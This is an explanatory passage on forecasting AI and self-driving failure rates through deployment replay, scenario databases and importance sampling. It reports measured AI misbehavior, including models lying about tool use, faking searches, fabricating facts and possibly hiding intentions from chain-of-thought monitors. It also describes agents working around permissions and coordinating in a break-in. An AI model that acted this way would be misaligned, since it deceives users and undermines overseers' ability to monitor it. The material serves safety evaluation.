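Developers of language models have less trouble collecting such data, because their products store conversations as a matter of course. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's logs to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They did not fit curves to the recordings but replayed them, as some vehicle researchers had done with stretches of naturalistic driving to test collision avoidance systems. Their procedure, deployment simulation, has five steps:

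1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard what follows.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix a list of categories and the grading instructions for each, and have another model grade the responses. The share that falls into a category is the forecast for that category.
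5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Situations appear in recorded use in their real proportions, as they do in mile-based testing, so the result is already a rate per response.

Williams and colleagues tried this on the reasoning models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The resulting rates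 therefore describe ordinary chat and cover little of what people now use agents for.

The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, well after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the main results are therefore blind, but not strictly pre-release. The team later found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had made the method look better than it was.

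### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Williams and colleagues looked at categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had provoked misbehavior before, got it right in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, which the prompts never elicited from any of the models, so the tests could not predict a direction.

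Thirteen cases is a small sample, though, and a developer cannot know before release which changes will be large. Across all 27 cases, including those in which little changed, the simulation was right in 20 and the older tests were right in 16.

The forecast rates were usually not far off either. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the forecast were 10 cases per 100,000 responses, an error of that size would mean the real rate was about 7 or 15.

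But an even simpler forecast is that the new model will behave like the last one, and for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did not beat it. The simulation had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was slightly worse on average on the score that the team had registered in advance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Many rates had barely changed, and for those the simulation's errors were larger than the change it was supposed to detect.

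The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
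| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. On the registered score, the gain from the first prediction and the loss from the second nearly cancel. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. At 10 million responses a day, a developer who trusted the forecast would expect 170 cases daily and get 3,520. A forecast that assumed GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of about 3.

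A good forecast also does not show that the graders are right, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate after release. If they miss half of all deception both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. To identify deceptive behaviors, the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave steps out of this reasoning or learn to hide their intentions in it.

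The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has been tested on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found in retrospect that a replay would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. If the audit never misses a behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample, as they assume, they can rule out new behaviors with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. A behavior at that rate would occur 20 times on average in the sample and would have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. A behavior just below that rate could still occur about 280 times a day if the model produced 10 million responses a day.

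### Why the replay environment caused the largest errors

A forecast of this kind can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay environment does not match the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes. After GPT-5.4's release, they replayed it on openings from its own real conversations. Since the traffic was the same, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of the change in traffic, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed rates on old and new openings in the same environment.

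The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking, at least a factor of 8 out of the 21 came from the environment.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replayed responses with different software from the system that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to such a difference because it depends on which tools the model has and what those tools return. Disallowed content depends mostly on the conversation's text, which a replay copies exactly, and the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in that category were all within a factor of 4.

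Changes in traffic mattered little, which is encouraging, but the test was easy because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart and served the same kind of chat. Even so, in a typical category the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it did between releases. Some of that variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. Road researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to pool ten years of recordings or use only the latest.

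### What outsiders can do with public logs

Few people outside OpenAI can replay its conversations, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with each of three newer models. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers used the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers then compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT.

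The WildChat replay had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore distinguish a behavior that occurs in one response per thousand from one that occurs in one per hundred thousand, but could not reliably tell whether a new release was better than the last.

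Outsiders also cannot read the models' chains of thought. Without them, the average error for deception and similar behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so the dataset may not work as well for other companies' models. It also contains only chat, so an auditor of coding agents would need a public record of agent tasks, including the files and tools involved. Companies and their customers have good reasons not to publish such records.

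### Coding agents and simulated tools

An agent's log is much harder to replay than a chat. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since. Recreating all of them as they were may be impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

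Williams and colleagues used a second language model to play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes what the command would have returned. They tested the idea on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex. A simulator working from the conversation alone would have to invent a great deal, so they gave it four aids:

- The record of the original task. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including errors such as a lost connection.
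- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside access.
- A database of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time. With all four it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real tasks. (In the chat experiments, replays had been about as hard to recognize. GPT-5.2 classified roughly 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests.)

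This is good evidence that the simulator can imitate routine work, but weaker evidence that it can imitate anything unusual. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may make the same mistakes about what a server would plausibly return. The sample included only tasks for which the researchers had the complete code. In the comparison of misbehavior rates, GPT-5.4 was repeating its own earlier work, so the original records were as useful as they could be. The purpose was to forecast how the next model, GPT-5.5, would behave, and it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of the simulation. Williams and colleagues do not report how GPT-5.5 behaved after release, so the last of the five steps is still missing for agents.

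### When the new model changes the situations

Deployment simulation assumes that the new model will encounter the same situations as the old one. OpenAI's experiments support this for similar chat models released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools.

Recorded conversations don't show how an assistant will use a tool it didn't have when they were recorded. If a company gives its assistant access to users' email for the first time, no old conversation contains a request to clear out an inbox, so replaying them can't show how often the assistant would delete the wrong messages. Users also change what they ask for as they learn what a model can do. Once they find that it can handle a whole project, they stop asking it to write single functions, and the old kinds of requests make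 up a smaller share of its work.

Agents raise a further difficulty, because much of what an agent encounters depends on its own earlier actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old agent usually gave up when it lacked permission and searched for a way around the restriction in only 1 task out of 1,000. If 2% of those searches ended in a serious violation, they caused 20 violations per million tasks. If the new agent is more persistent and searches for a way around in 5% of tasks, with the same 2% chance of a violation each time, it would commit 1,000 per million. Testers who started the new agent from points sampled in the old agent's logs would still find only about 20 per million tasks, because the logs contain so few of these searches.

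Replaying each task from the user's request avoids part of this problem, since the new agent then takes every step itself. But once it leaves the old agent's path, the original record is less useful and the simulator has to generate more of what the agent finds. If the agent tries a password that the old one never tried, the simulator has to accept or reject it, and that may determine whether a violation follows. The simulation is therefore least reliable for new behavior. For example, OpenAI's agents used a message board in the July 2026 break-in, and nobody could have replayed its messages beforehand because they did not exist until the agents began writing to one another.

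Replaying recorded conversations can miss rare failures even if the situations stay the same. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

When exposure changes, developers can record again with the new system in use, as they do for automated vehicles. A developer can release a model to a small share of users first, measure which situations arise, and update the forecast before releasing it to everyone. This is quicker for software than for vehicles. In Williams and colleagues' study, measurement began a week after release and lasted two weeks. But the first users face any failures the replay missed, so a limited release is suitable only for failures that the developer can tolerate happening a few times.

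## Scenario databases and the situations they leave out

Recordings can show how often other cars cut in, but engineers also need a list of the other situations a vehicle might have to handle, which they keep in a scenario database. A database contains only situations that somebody has recorded or thought of, so its users need a way to judge what is missing.

### One cut-in at four levels

Engineers describe the same scenario at several levels of detail. Zhao and colleagues list four, and the table shows the cut-in from the previous section at each level.

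| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | On a highway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the automated vehicle |
| Abstract | The same description in a form that software can read | Vehicle B, ahead of vehicle A in the adjacent lane, changes into A's lane |
| Logical | A range for each value | Both vehicles travel at 2 to 40 meters per second, and the gap is 0.1 to 75 meters |
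| Concrete | One value for everything | B travels at 25 meters per second and A at 29, and the gap is 20 meters |

Many engineers skip the abstract level and talk only about functional, logical and concrete scenarios. Even the concrete example in the table leaves out how quickly the other car changes lanes and whether the road is wet.

De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) review ways to measure scenarios in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*. They call a scenario description complete if it contains all the information necessary for a meaningful analysis. The necessary information depends on the vehicle being tested. Testers must specify the other car's color if the system might react differently to different colors, but can leave it out if the system doesn't use cameras. Software can check whether a file follows the standard format for simulators,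 but a file that does can still describe two cars driving through each other.

### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records are an obvious source of scenarios. In 2007, researchers for the US Department of Transportation sorted police-reported crashes into 37 types by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. These types show where human drivers fail, but an automated vehicle may fail where people rarely do, for example by braking for a pedestrian pictured in an advertisement on the side of a bus.

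Recordings of ordinary driving add everyday situations and their frequencies, but few rare situations. Experts can supply some of the rare ones by asking what could go wrong inside the vehicle. ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based evaluation, sorts hazards by whether they affect perception, planning or control. Software can also generate scenarios by combining elements or by searching for parameter values that cause a crash. This produces many scenarios nobody has seen, including near-duplicates and some that could never happen.

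Germany's PEGASUS project, which ran from 2016 to 2019, combined several of these sources to test a system for highway driving. It turned recordings and crash data into logical scenarios and described each one in six layers: the road, its signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the weather, and digital information such as map data. Working through the layers in order makes people less likely to forget something like roadworks, but it doesn't show whether they have thought of everything.

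A Warwick research group manages Safety Pool, the world's largest public scenario database for automated driving, according to the University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* page. Organizations use it to exchange scenarios, so a company can test its vehicles in situations that only another company's cars have encountered. A shared database is less useful for recording exposure, meaning how often a scenario occurs. Cut-ins happen at different rates in Birmingham and on a rural highway, so de Gelder and colleagues see little point in storing exposure with a scenario before anyone knows which vehicle it will test.

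The European SUNRISE project connects existing databases instead of building another. Its framework lets a tester search several of them, choose concrete values for the scenarios, and assign each test to a simulator, a test track or other equipment. The tester then assembles the results into an argument for or against approval. If the vehicle passes, monitoring continues on the road, and any new situations go into the databases.

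### Unknown hazards and excusable crashes

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera that is working as designed. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous for a given system. Engineers can fix the system to handle the known hazardous scenarios, but they also have to search for unknown hazardous ones, because a database contains only known scenarios.

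No vehicle can avoid every crash, so regulators need to decide which crashes to count as failures. ISO 34502 and UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, both use the test of whether a crash was reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

"Reasonably foreseeable" can be defined statistically. De Gelder and colleagues describe a method by Nakamura and colleagues, who fit distributions to the parameters of cut-ins and count the range containing 99% of cases as foreseeable. At the rate of one cut-in every 3 miles estimated from the Ann Arbor recordings, a fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet more than 3,000 cut-ins a day outside that range. Some would be harmless, with unusually long gaps, but the method would also treat the others as unforeseeable, even though they would happen every day.

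The method also assumes that the parameters are independent. De Gelder and Op den Camp have proposed two alternatives, one that drops this assumption and one that models extreme values separately instead of relying on a curve fitted mostly to ordinary cases.

Whether a crash is preventable depends on physics. Suppose a vehicle closes on the car ahead at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of a. If the other car keeps its speed, the vehicle avoids a crash as long as

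**time to collision ≥ v / (2a) + t**

Regulation No. 157 uses a formula of this kind for cut-ins, with 6 meters per second squared for a and 0.35 seconds for t. In the concrete scenario above, the closing speed is 4 meters per second, so the vehicle needs about 0.7 seconds to avoid a crash and has 5 seconds. If a car instead cut in 15 meters ahead with a closing speed of 15 meters per second, the vehicle would need 1.6 seconds but have only 1 second, so the rule would not require it to avoid the crash.

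This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a crash rate also includes excusable crashes. A vehicle that slowed down when it detected the other car drifting toward the lane marking might have avoided this crash. The group that planned the UN's scenario catalogue seems to have recognized the problem. According to the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2022), the catalogue was not to be limited to avoidable and reasonably foreseeable scenarios.

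### What approval rules accept as evidence

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

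The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after release than on passing a fixed list of scenarios. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Scenario tests are part of that evidence.

Much of this evidence will come from simulators, which must meet what WAM calls strict credibility criteria. Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible statistical criterion. In their example, engineers run 500 scenarios on the road and see a near miss in 17 (3.4%). A simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but reach only 83%, so the simulator fails. After they improve it, the simulator produces 58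 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

The check works because near misses are common in the example. If the engineers had counted crashes instead, their 500 road scenarios would probably have contained none, and a simulator in which nothing crashed would have looked perfect. Zhao and colleagues warn of this problem and say that trust in a simulator must also depend on its physical models and the quality of its development.

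EU rules give scenarios a more definite role. The 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles sets parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's results, including simulation results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a list of tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometers per hour. In one test, the tester puts the smallest road user that the system can detect in up to eight places, including behind a curve and near the top of a downward ramp. The manufacturer selects the tests that fit the system's operational design domain, while the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios.

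The parking rule requires the car to avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path as it drives, with no exception for unpreventable crashes. At 30 kilometers per hour, a car that brakes at 6 meters per second squared stops in about 6 meters once it begins to brake, so regulators can ask for much more in a parking garage than on a highway.

In *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, the French Ministry of Ecological Transition says the EU's scenario lists still appear insufficient for ordinary roads. Most of the scenarios involve the automated vehicle and one other road user. The ministry proposes adding other road users, such as a vehicle that hides the one about to cause a collision.

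### Three meanings of coverage

A company that reports 95% coverage could mean, among other things, that it has tested 95 of the 100 scenario types on its list. This measures variety, and the result depends on the list. If the company splits one well-tested type into ten, its coverage goes up without any new tests.

Coverage can also refer to the range of values tested within a scenario type. Suppose engineers divide each of the three values that define a cut-in into ten steps. Ten tests can cover every step of every value, so a measure that scores each value separately would give 100% coverage. But those tests cover only 1% of the 1,000 possible combinations, and they may miss the dangerous cut-ins, which combine a short gap with a high closing speed. At least one of the published measures that de Gelder and colleagues review scores values separately in this way.

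The third meaning is the share of real driving that the scenarios represent. If the five missing types account for a fifth of all situations on the road, the company's tests represent 80% of real driving. If those types are very rare, the tests could represent 99.99%. Of the three meanings, only this share can be used to calculate a failure rate. Even a share of 99.99% doesn't guarantee safety, because the missing 0.01% may be exceptionally dangerous.

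Low coverage isn't always a defect. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a list with no scenarios in which it rains inside a tunnel.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic failures, analysts rate exposure by placing each situation in one of five classes, from "incredible" to almost certain on every drive. De Gelder has instead estimated the expected number of encounters per hour for each type of scenario from recordings, such as a dataset covering 6,000 kilometers of public roads. Over that distance, a situation that arises once every 10,000 kilometers on average has a 55% chance of not appearing. Researchers can gauge the uncertainty of such estimates by repeatedly resampling the recorded scenarios and checking how much the results vary, but resampling cannot produce a type of scenario that the cars never encountered.

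Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a dataset is complete. De Gelder measured how uncertain the estimated distribution still is, but that uncertainty falls to zero only with infinite data. Another group counts the distinct sequences of maneuvers and waits for the count to level off, without knowing what number it should reach. A third group extrapolates the growth in coverage to estimate the total, and so the percentage covered so far, but this estimate is only as accurate as the curve used for the extrapolation.

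De Gelder and colleagues also describe a simpler check, which calculates the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario in the database. If 5% of the time falls within none of them, the database is missing something, and engineers can watch those parts of the recordings to find out what.

### The chance that the next task is new

Statisticians can estimate how much of real use a list leaves out without knowing how many types exist. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company logs 10,000 agent tasks and sorts them into types, and 40 of the types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then

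**chance that the next task is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / tasks logged = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%**

This is because 40 of the 10,000 tasks in the log are each the only one of their type. A task removed at random therefore has a 0.4% chance of having no match among the remaining 9,999. If the tasks arrived in random order, the next task is in much the same position as the removed one, so it has about the same chance of being a new type.

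If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the estimate's 95% interval at roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. At 10 million tasks a day, 0.4% would mean about 40,000 tasks of types missing from the log.

The Good-Turing estimate bounds how often an agent will meet new tasks, but not how much harm will result. In the terms of ISO 21448, it measures exposure to the unknown areas without dividing them into safe and hazardous. If the agent fails in 1 out of 1,000 new tasks, those tasks add 4 failures per million tasks overall. If it fails in half of them, they add 2,000. The only certain limit is 4,000 per million, the rate if it fails in every new task, which is far too high to help a developer who wants to show a rate of one per million. The estimate also leaves out failures in familiar tasks and the severity of any failure.

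Reducing the share of new tasks to one in a million would take at least a million logged tasks, even if only one task type appeared exactly once. If 40 types still did, it would take 40 million.

The estimate also depends on how the company defines a type. If it puts all 40 one-off types into one "other" category, the estimate falls to zero. If it treats every difference in wording as a new type, nearly every task is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. A good definition would group tasks in which the agent behaves in much the same way, but the company would have to test many tasks of each type to check that. The estimate also holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same.

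### What a pass rate says about safety

Defenders of scenario-based testing argue that it exposes a vehicle to hazards it might not meet in years of ordinary driving. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, go further and argue that safe driving consists of handling a limited number of conflicts, such as merging, overtaking and crossing an intersection. In each one, they say, the vehicle has to deal with only two other vehicles, the one ahead and the first to arrive from the side. Testers can then calculate the hardest cases in which the vehicle can still act safely.

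Suppose a vehicle waiting to cross a main road must travel 10 meters to get clear. If it accelerates at 2 meters per second squared, this takes 3.2 seconds, during which a car arriving at 15 meters per second covers 47 meters. The vehicle should wait if that car is closer than 47 meters, and can go if the car is further away and there is room to stop on the other side. Placing the car close to the 47-meter limit tests whether the vehicle can distinguish the two cases. When Li and colleagues tested four autopilots in this way, their results differed significantly from those of the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores autopilots in simulated traffic.

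Zhao and colleagues object that results like these do not give a failure rate until testers weight them by exposure. They also think testers should decide when to stop based on the remaining risk. Testers now often use coverage instead, which requires them to divide continuous values into arbitrary steps.

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) criticize common practice for including tests that are impossible to pass, such as a sudden cut-in that leaves no room to brake. Failing them unfairly counts against the vehicle. Other tests are too easy. For example, a vehicle passes if it drives through a green light without changing speed, though it might have done the same at a red one.

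Even a well-designed test may be weak evidence of how an autopilot handles similar situations. According to Li and colleagues, most test methods assume that autopilots have two properties, rationality and determinacy. Rationality means that an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. Determinacy means that if it completes a maneuver from one starting point, it also completes it from every point along the way. In the crossing example, an irrational autopilot might wait correctly when the arriving car is 40 meters away, but at 60 meters decide to go, hesitate halfway and get hit. Most of the eight autopilots they tested lacked these properties. They conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees of the autopilots' essential properties.

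Rationality would be extremely valuable because passing at the boundary would then guarantee passing in every easier case. A few tests could clear a whole logical scenario, and testers would not need to know the exposure, meaning how often each case arises.

Defenders of scenario-based testing can reply that they never offered the pass rate as a failure rate. In the SUNRISE framework, the safety case can weight scenarios by exposure, and monitoring after release can check whether the assumed exposures were right. De Gelder and colleagues say that measures of how dangerous a scenario is do not by themselves establish a system's overall safety. Defenders can add that their critics have no practical substitute, since a fleet cannot drive 275 million miles before every release.

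This is a good reason to keep running scenario tests, but it doesn't answer the statistical objection, because monitoring can check the assumed exposures only after the vehicle is on the road. The tests alone can show only that the vehicle handled these particular situations, some of which it might otherwise have first met with passengers on board.

### Could an AI agent have an operational design domain?

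Three numbers can roughly describe a cut-in, but an agent's situation consists of text, tools, permissions and goals. Testers can still write a functional scenario for it, such as "the agent lacks a permission it needs to finish the task", and a concrete one with the exact request, files and accounts.

The logical level is harder to define for AI agents. Engineers who have tested gaps of 10 and 20 meters can make a fair guess about 15, but there is no midpoint between "please finish this today" and "I'll lose my job if this isn't done". Ten tool calls by an agent with 20 tools can also follow about 10 trillion different sequences, before counting the inputs to each call.

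Agents are also unlikely to be rational in Li and colleagues' sense. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs in one of Anthropic's simulations, but in 0% of runs in a simplified copy of a real attack. It is hard to think of a measure of difficulty that would have ranked these two tests correctly beforehand. And because an agent can respond differently to the same task on each run, passing a concrete scenario once doesn't even guarantee that it will pass the same scenario again.

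A developer can make the problem smaller by restricting the agent, much as the EU's parking rule restricts the car to low speeds and parking areas. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might be able to read orders and issue refunds of up to $50, but not browse the web or run code. The developer can list the relevant conditions, such as whether the item arrived, how old the order is and whether the customer has already had a refund, and use the shop's records to find how often each combination occurs. The list and these frequencies are close to a usable operational design domain with exposures.

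The restriction also makes the Good-Turing estimate more informative. If 0.4% of tasks are of a new type, and no task can cost the shop more than $50, then new types of task cost it at most 20 cents per task, averaged over all tasks, however badly the agent handles them. The developer can calculate this limit without knowing what the new tasks are, but it holds only if the software enforces the agent's permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but weren't. The 20-cent figure also excludes harm that costs no money directly, such as revealing a customer's address.

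Customers can still write anything to the refund agent, including instructions designed to mislead it, so the limits of its domain are harder to detect than a car's. The parking rule requires a car that recognizes misuse or damage to go straight to a safe state, and an agent could similarly stop and hand the task to a person. But a car can detect many departures from its domain with ordinary sensors, such as those that measure speed or position, while an agent often has to judge from the text of a request, which may be worded to make it judge wrongly.

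A list of permitted tools hardly limits the domain of a general coding agent, because the tools usually include a shell, which lets the agent write and run its own programs. The developer can limit the damage by restricting which files, accounts and networks those programs can reach. But the domain still includes every program the agent could write within those limits, and nobody can list those programs in advance or say how often each will arise.

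## Importance sampling for estimating crash rates

Testers can run the dangerous scenarios in a database repeatedly, but failures are then far more frequent than in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this. If a test includes a situation 1,000 times as often as it occurs on the road, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure. Statisticians used the method in finance, insurance and telecommunications before vehicle researchers adopted it.

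### The estimator

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. By the exposure identity,

**rate in use = sum of p(x) × f(x)**

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

**rate in use = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)**

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, and the second sum is an average over cases drawn from q. To estimate it, the tester draws n cases from q, adds up the weights of the ones that fail, and divides the total by n. With continuous values such as speeds and gaps, p and q are probability densities and the sum becomes an integral, but the procedure is the same.

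This estimate is unbiased, meaning the results would average out to the true rate if testers repeated the whole exercise many times. This holds for any q that gives a nonzero probability to every case that can both occur and fail in real use. If q gives such a case zero probability, its term drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

The choice of q also determines how widely the estimates scatter. A formula from Zhao, Lam and colleagues can be rearranged to give the number of tests that brings the 95% margin of error down to 20%:

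**n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (W / rate − 1)**

W is the average weight of the failures that would happen in real use. In ordinary sampling every weight is 1, and the formula gives the same result as before, roughly 96 failures. W is small only if q makes the likely failures much more common than they are in real use. The ideal q would draw only cases that fail, in their natural proportions, so every weight would equal the failure rate and a single test would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this q without already knowing the rate, but a practical q should approximate it.

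### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle meets a severe situation on 1 trip in 10,000 and crashes on 2% of those trips. If it never crashes otherwise, its true rate is 2 crashes per million trips.

| How testers draw the trips | Weight of a severe trip | Tests needed for 20% precision |
|---|---|---|
| As in real use | 1 | 48 million |
| Half of them severe | 0.0002 | 9,500 |
| All of them severe | 0.0001 | 4,700 |

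If half of the trips are severe, 9,500 tests produce about 95 crashes. Each counts as 0.0002 of a crash, for a total of 0.019, and dividing by 9,500 gives a crash rate of 2 per million trips. Ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 times as many tests. Making every trip severe would halve the number of tests, but the tester would learn nothing about the 9,999 in 10,000 trips that are not severe.

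Suppose a situation that nobody has modeled also arises on one trip in a million and always ends in a crash, raising the true rate from 2 to 3 per million. If the simulator can't produce this situation, no number of tests will reveal it, and the estimates will converge to 2 per million.

Suppose instead that the simulator can produce the new crash, and that it occurs at its natural frequency among non-severe trips. The chance that it appears in 9,500 tests is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the tester will report about 2 crashes per million, with an interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 that excludes the true value of 3. When the new crash does appear, it will carry a weight of 2, which is 10,000 times that of a severe one, and the estimate will jump to about 212 per million. These outcomes average out to 3, so the method is still unbiased, but hardly any set of 9,500 tests will give an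 estimate near 3.

By the formula, the tester actually needs about 21 million tests with this q, not much better than the 32 million ordinary sampling would now take. The tester can't tell, because the margin of error is calculated from the same test data, which doesn't include the new situation. If the tester had known about the situation and given it a tenth of the tests, fewer than 5,000 in total would have been enough.

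### Cut-ins, up to 20,000 times faster

Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied the method to the Ann Arbor cut-ins. They drew each cut-in's gap and time to collision from distributions altered to make dangerous values more common, and kept the other car's speed as recorded. The vehicle under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. They based the emergency braking on published tests of a 2011 Volvo V60, but warn that this is an approximation and may not represent production vehicles well.

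They estimated the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries. A conflict meant that the vehicle entered a zone from 4 feet in front of the other car to 30 feet behind it, and a crash meant that the gap closed completely. For injuries, they counted each crash as the probability of at least a moderate injury at that impact speed, which is possible because the estimator works with fractions as well as zeros and ones. The table compares the miles needed for a margin of error of 20% at 80% confidence.

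| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Simulated miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these ratios. For conflicts, it reduced the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between cut-ins. The recording cars met one cut-in with a closing gap every 7.6 miles, but a simulated cut-in covered only about 70 meters. Replaying recorded cut-ins without any weighting would also give the factor of 170.

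The accelerated simulation converged to the same conflict rate as the ordinary one, which is good evidence that the researchers' weights were correct. But both simulations used the same models of cut-ins and of the vehicle, so the comparison can't show whether either model matches real driving.

### Finding a good test distribution

Zhao, Lam and colleagues found their altered curves with the cross-entropy method, which learns q from the failures it has produced so far. It works in rounds:

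1. Draw some cases from the current q and run them.
2. Keep those that failed, with their importance weights.
3. Refit q so that it resembles the weighted failures as closely as possible.
4. Repeat until q stops changing, then use the final q to estimate the rate.

The method is named after the measure of difference between two distributions that its refitting step minimizes. Each round of the search for crashes used 500 simulated cut-ins. The method made short times to collision more common and hardly changed the gaps, presumably because the emergency brakes react to time to collision. For conflicts, which depend on distance, it changed the gaps and hardly changed the times to collision.

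If the first round contains no failures, testers have nothing to fit q to, so they usually begin with a milder event. For example, they might fit q to the most dangerous 10% of cases in the first round, draw new cases from q, and repeat until the most dangerous 10% are crashes.

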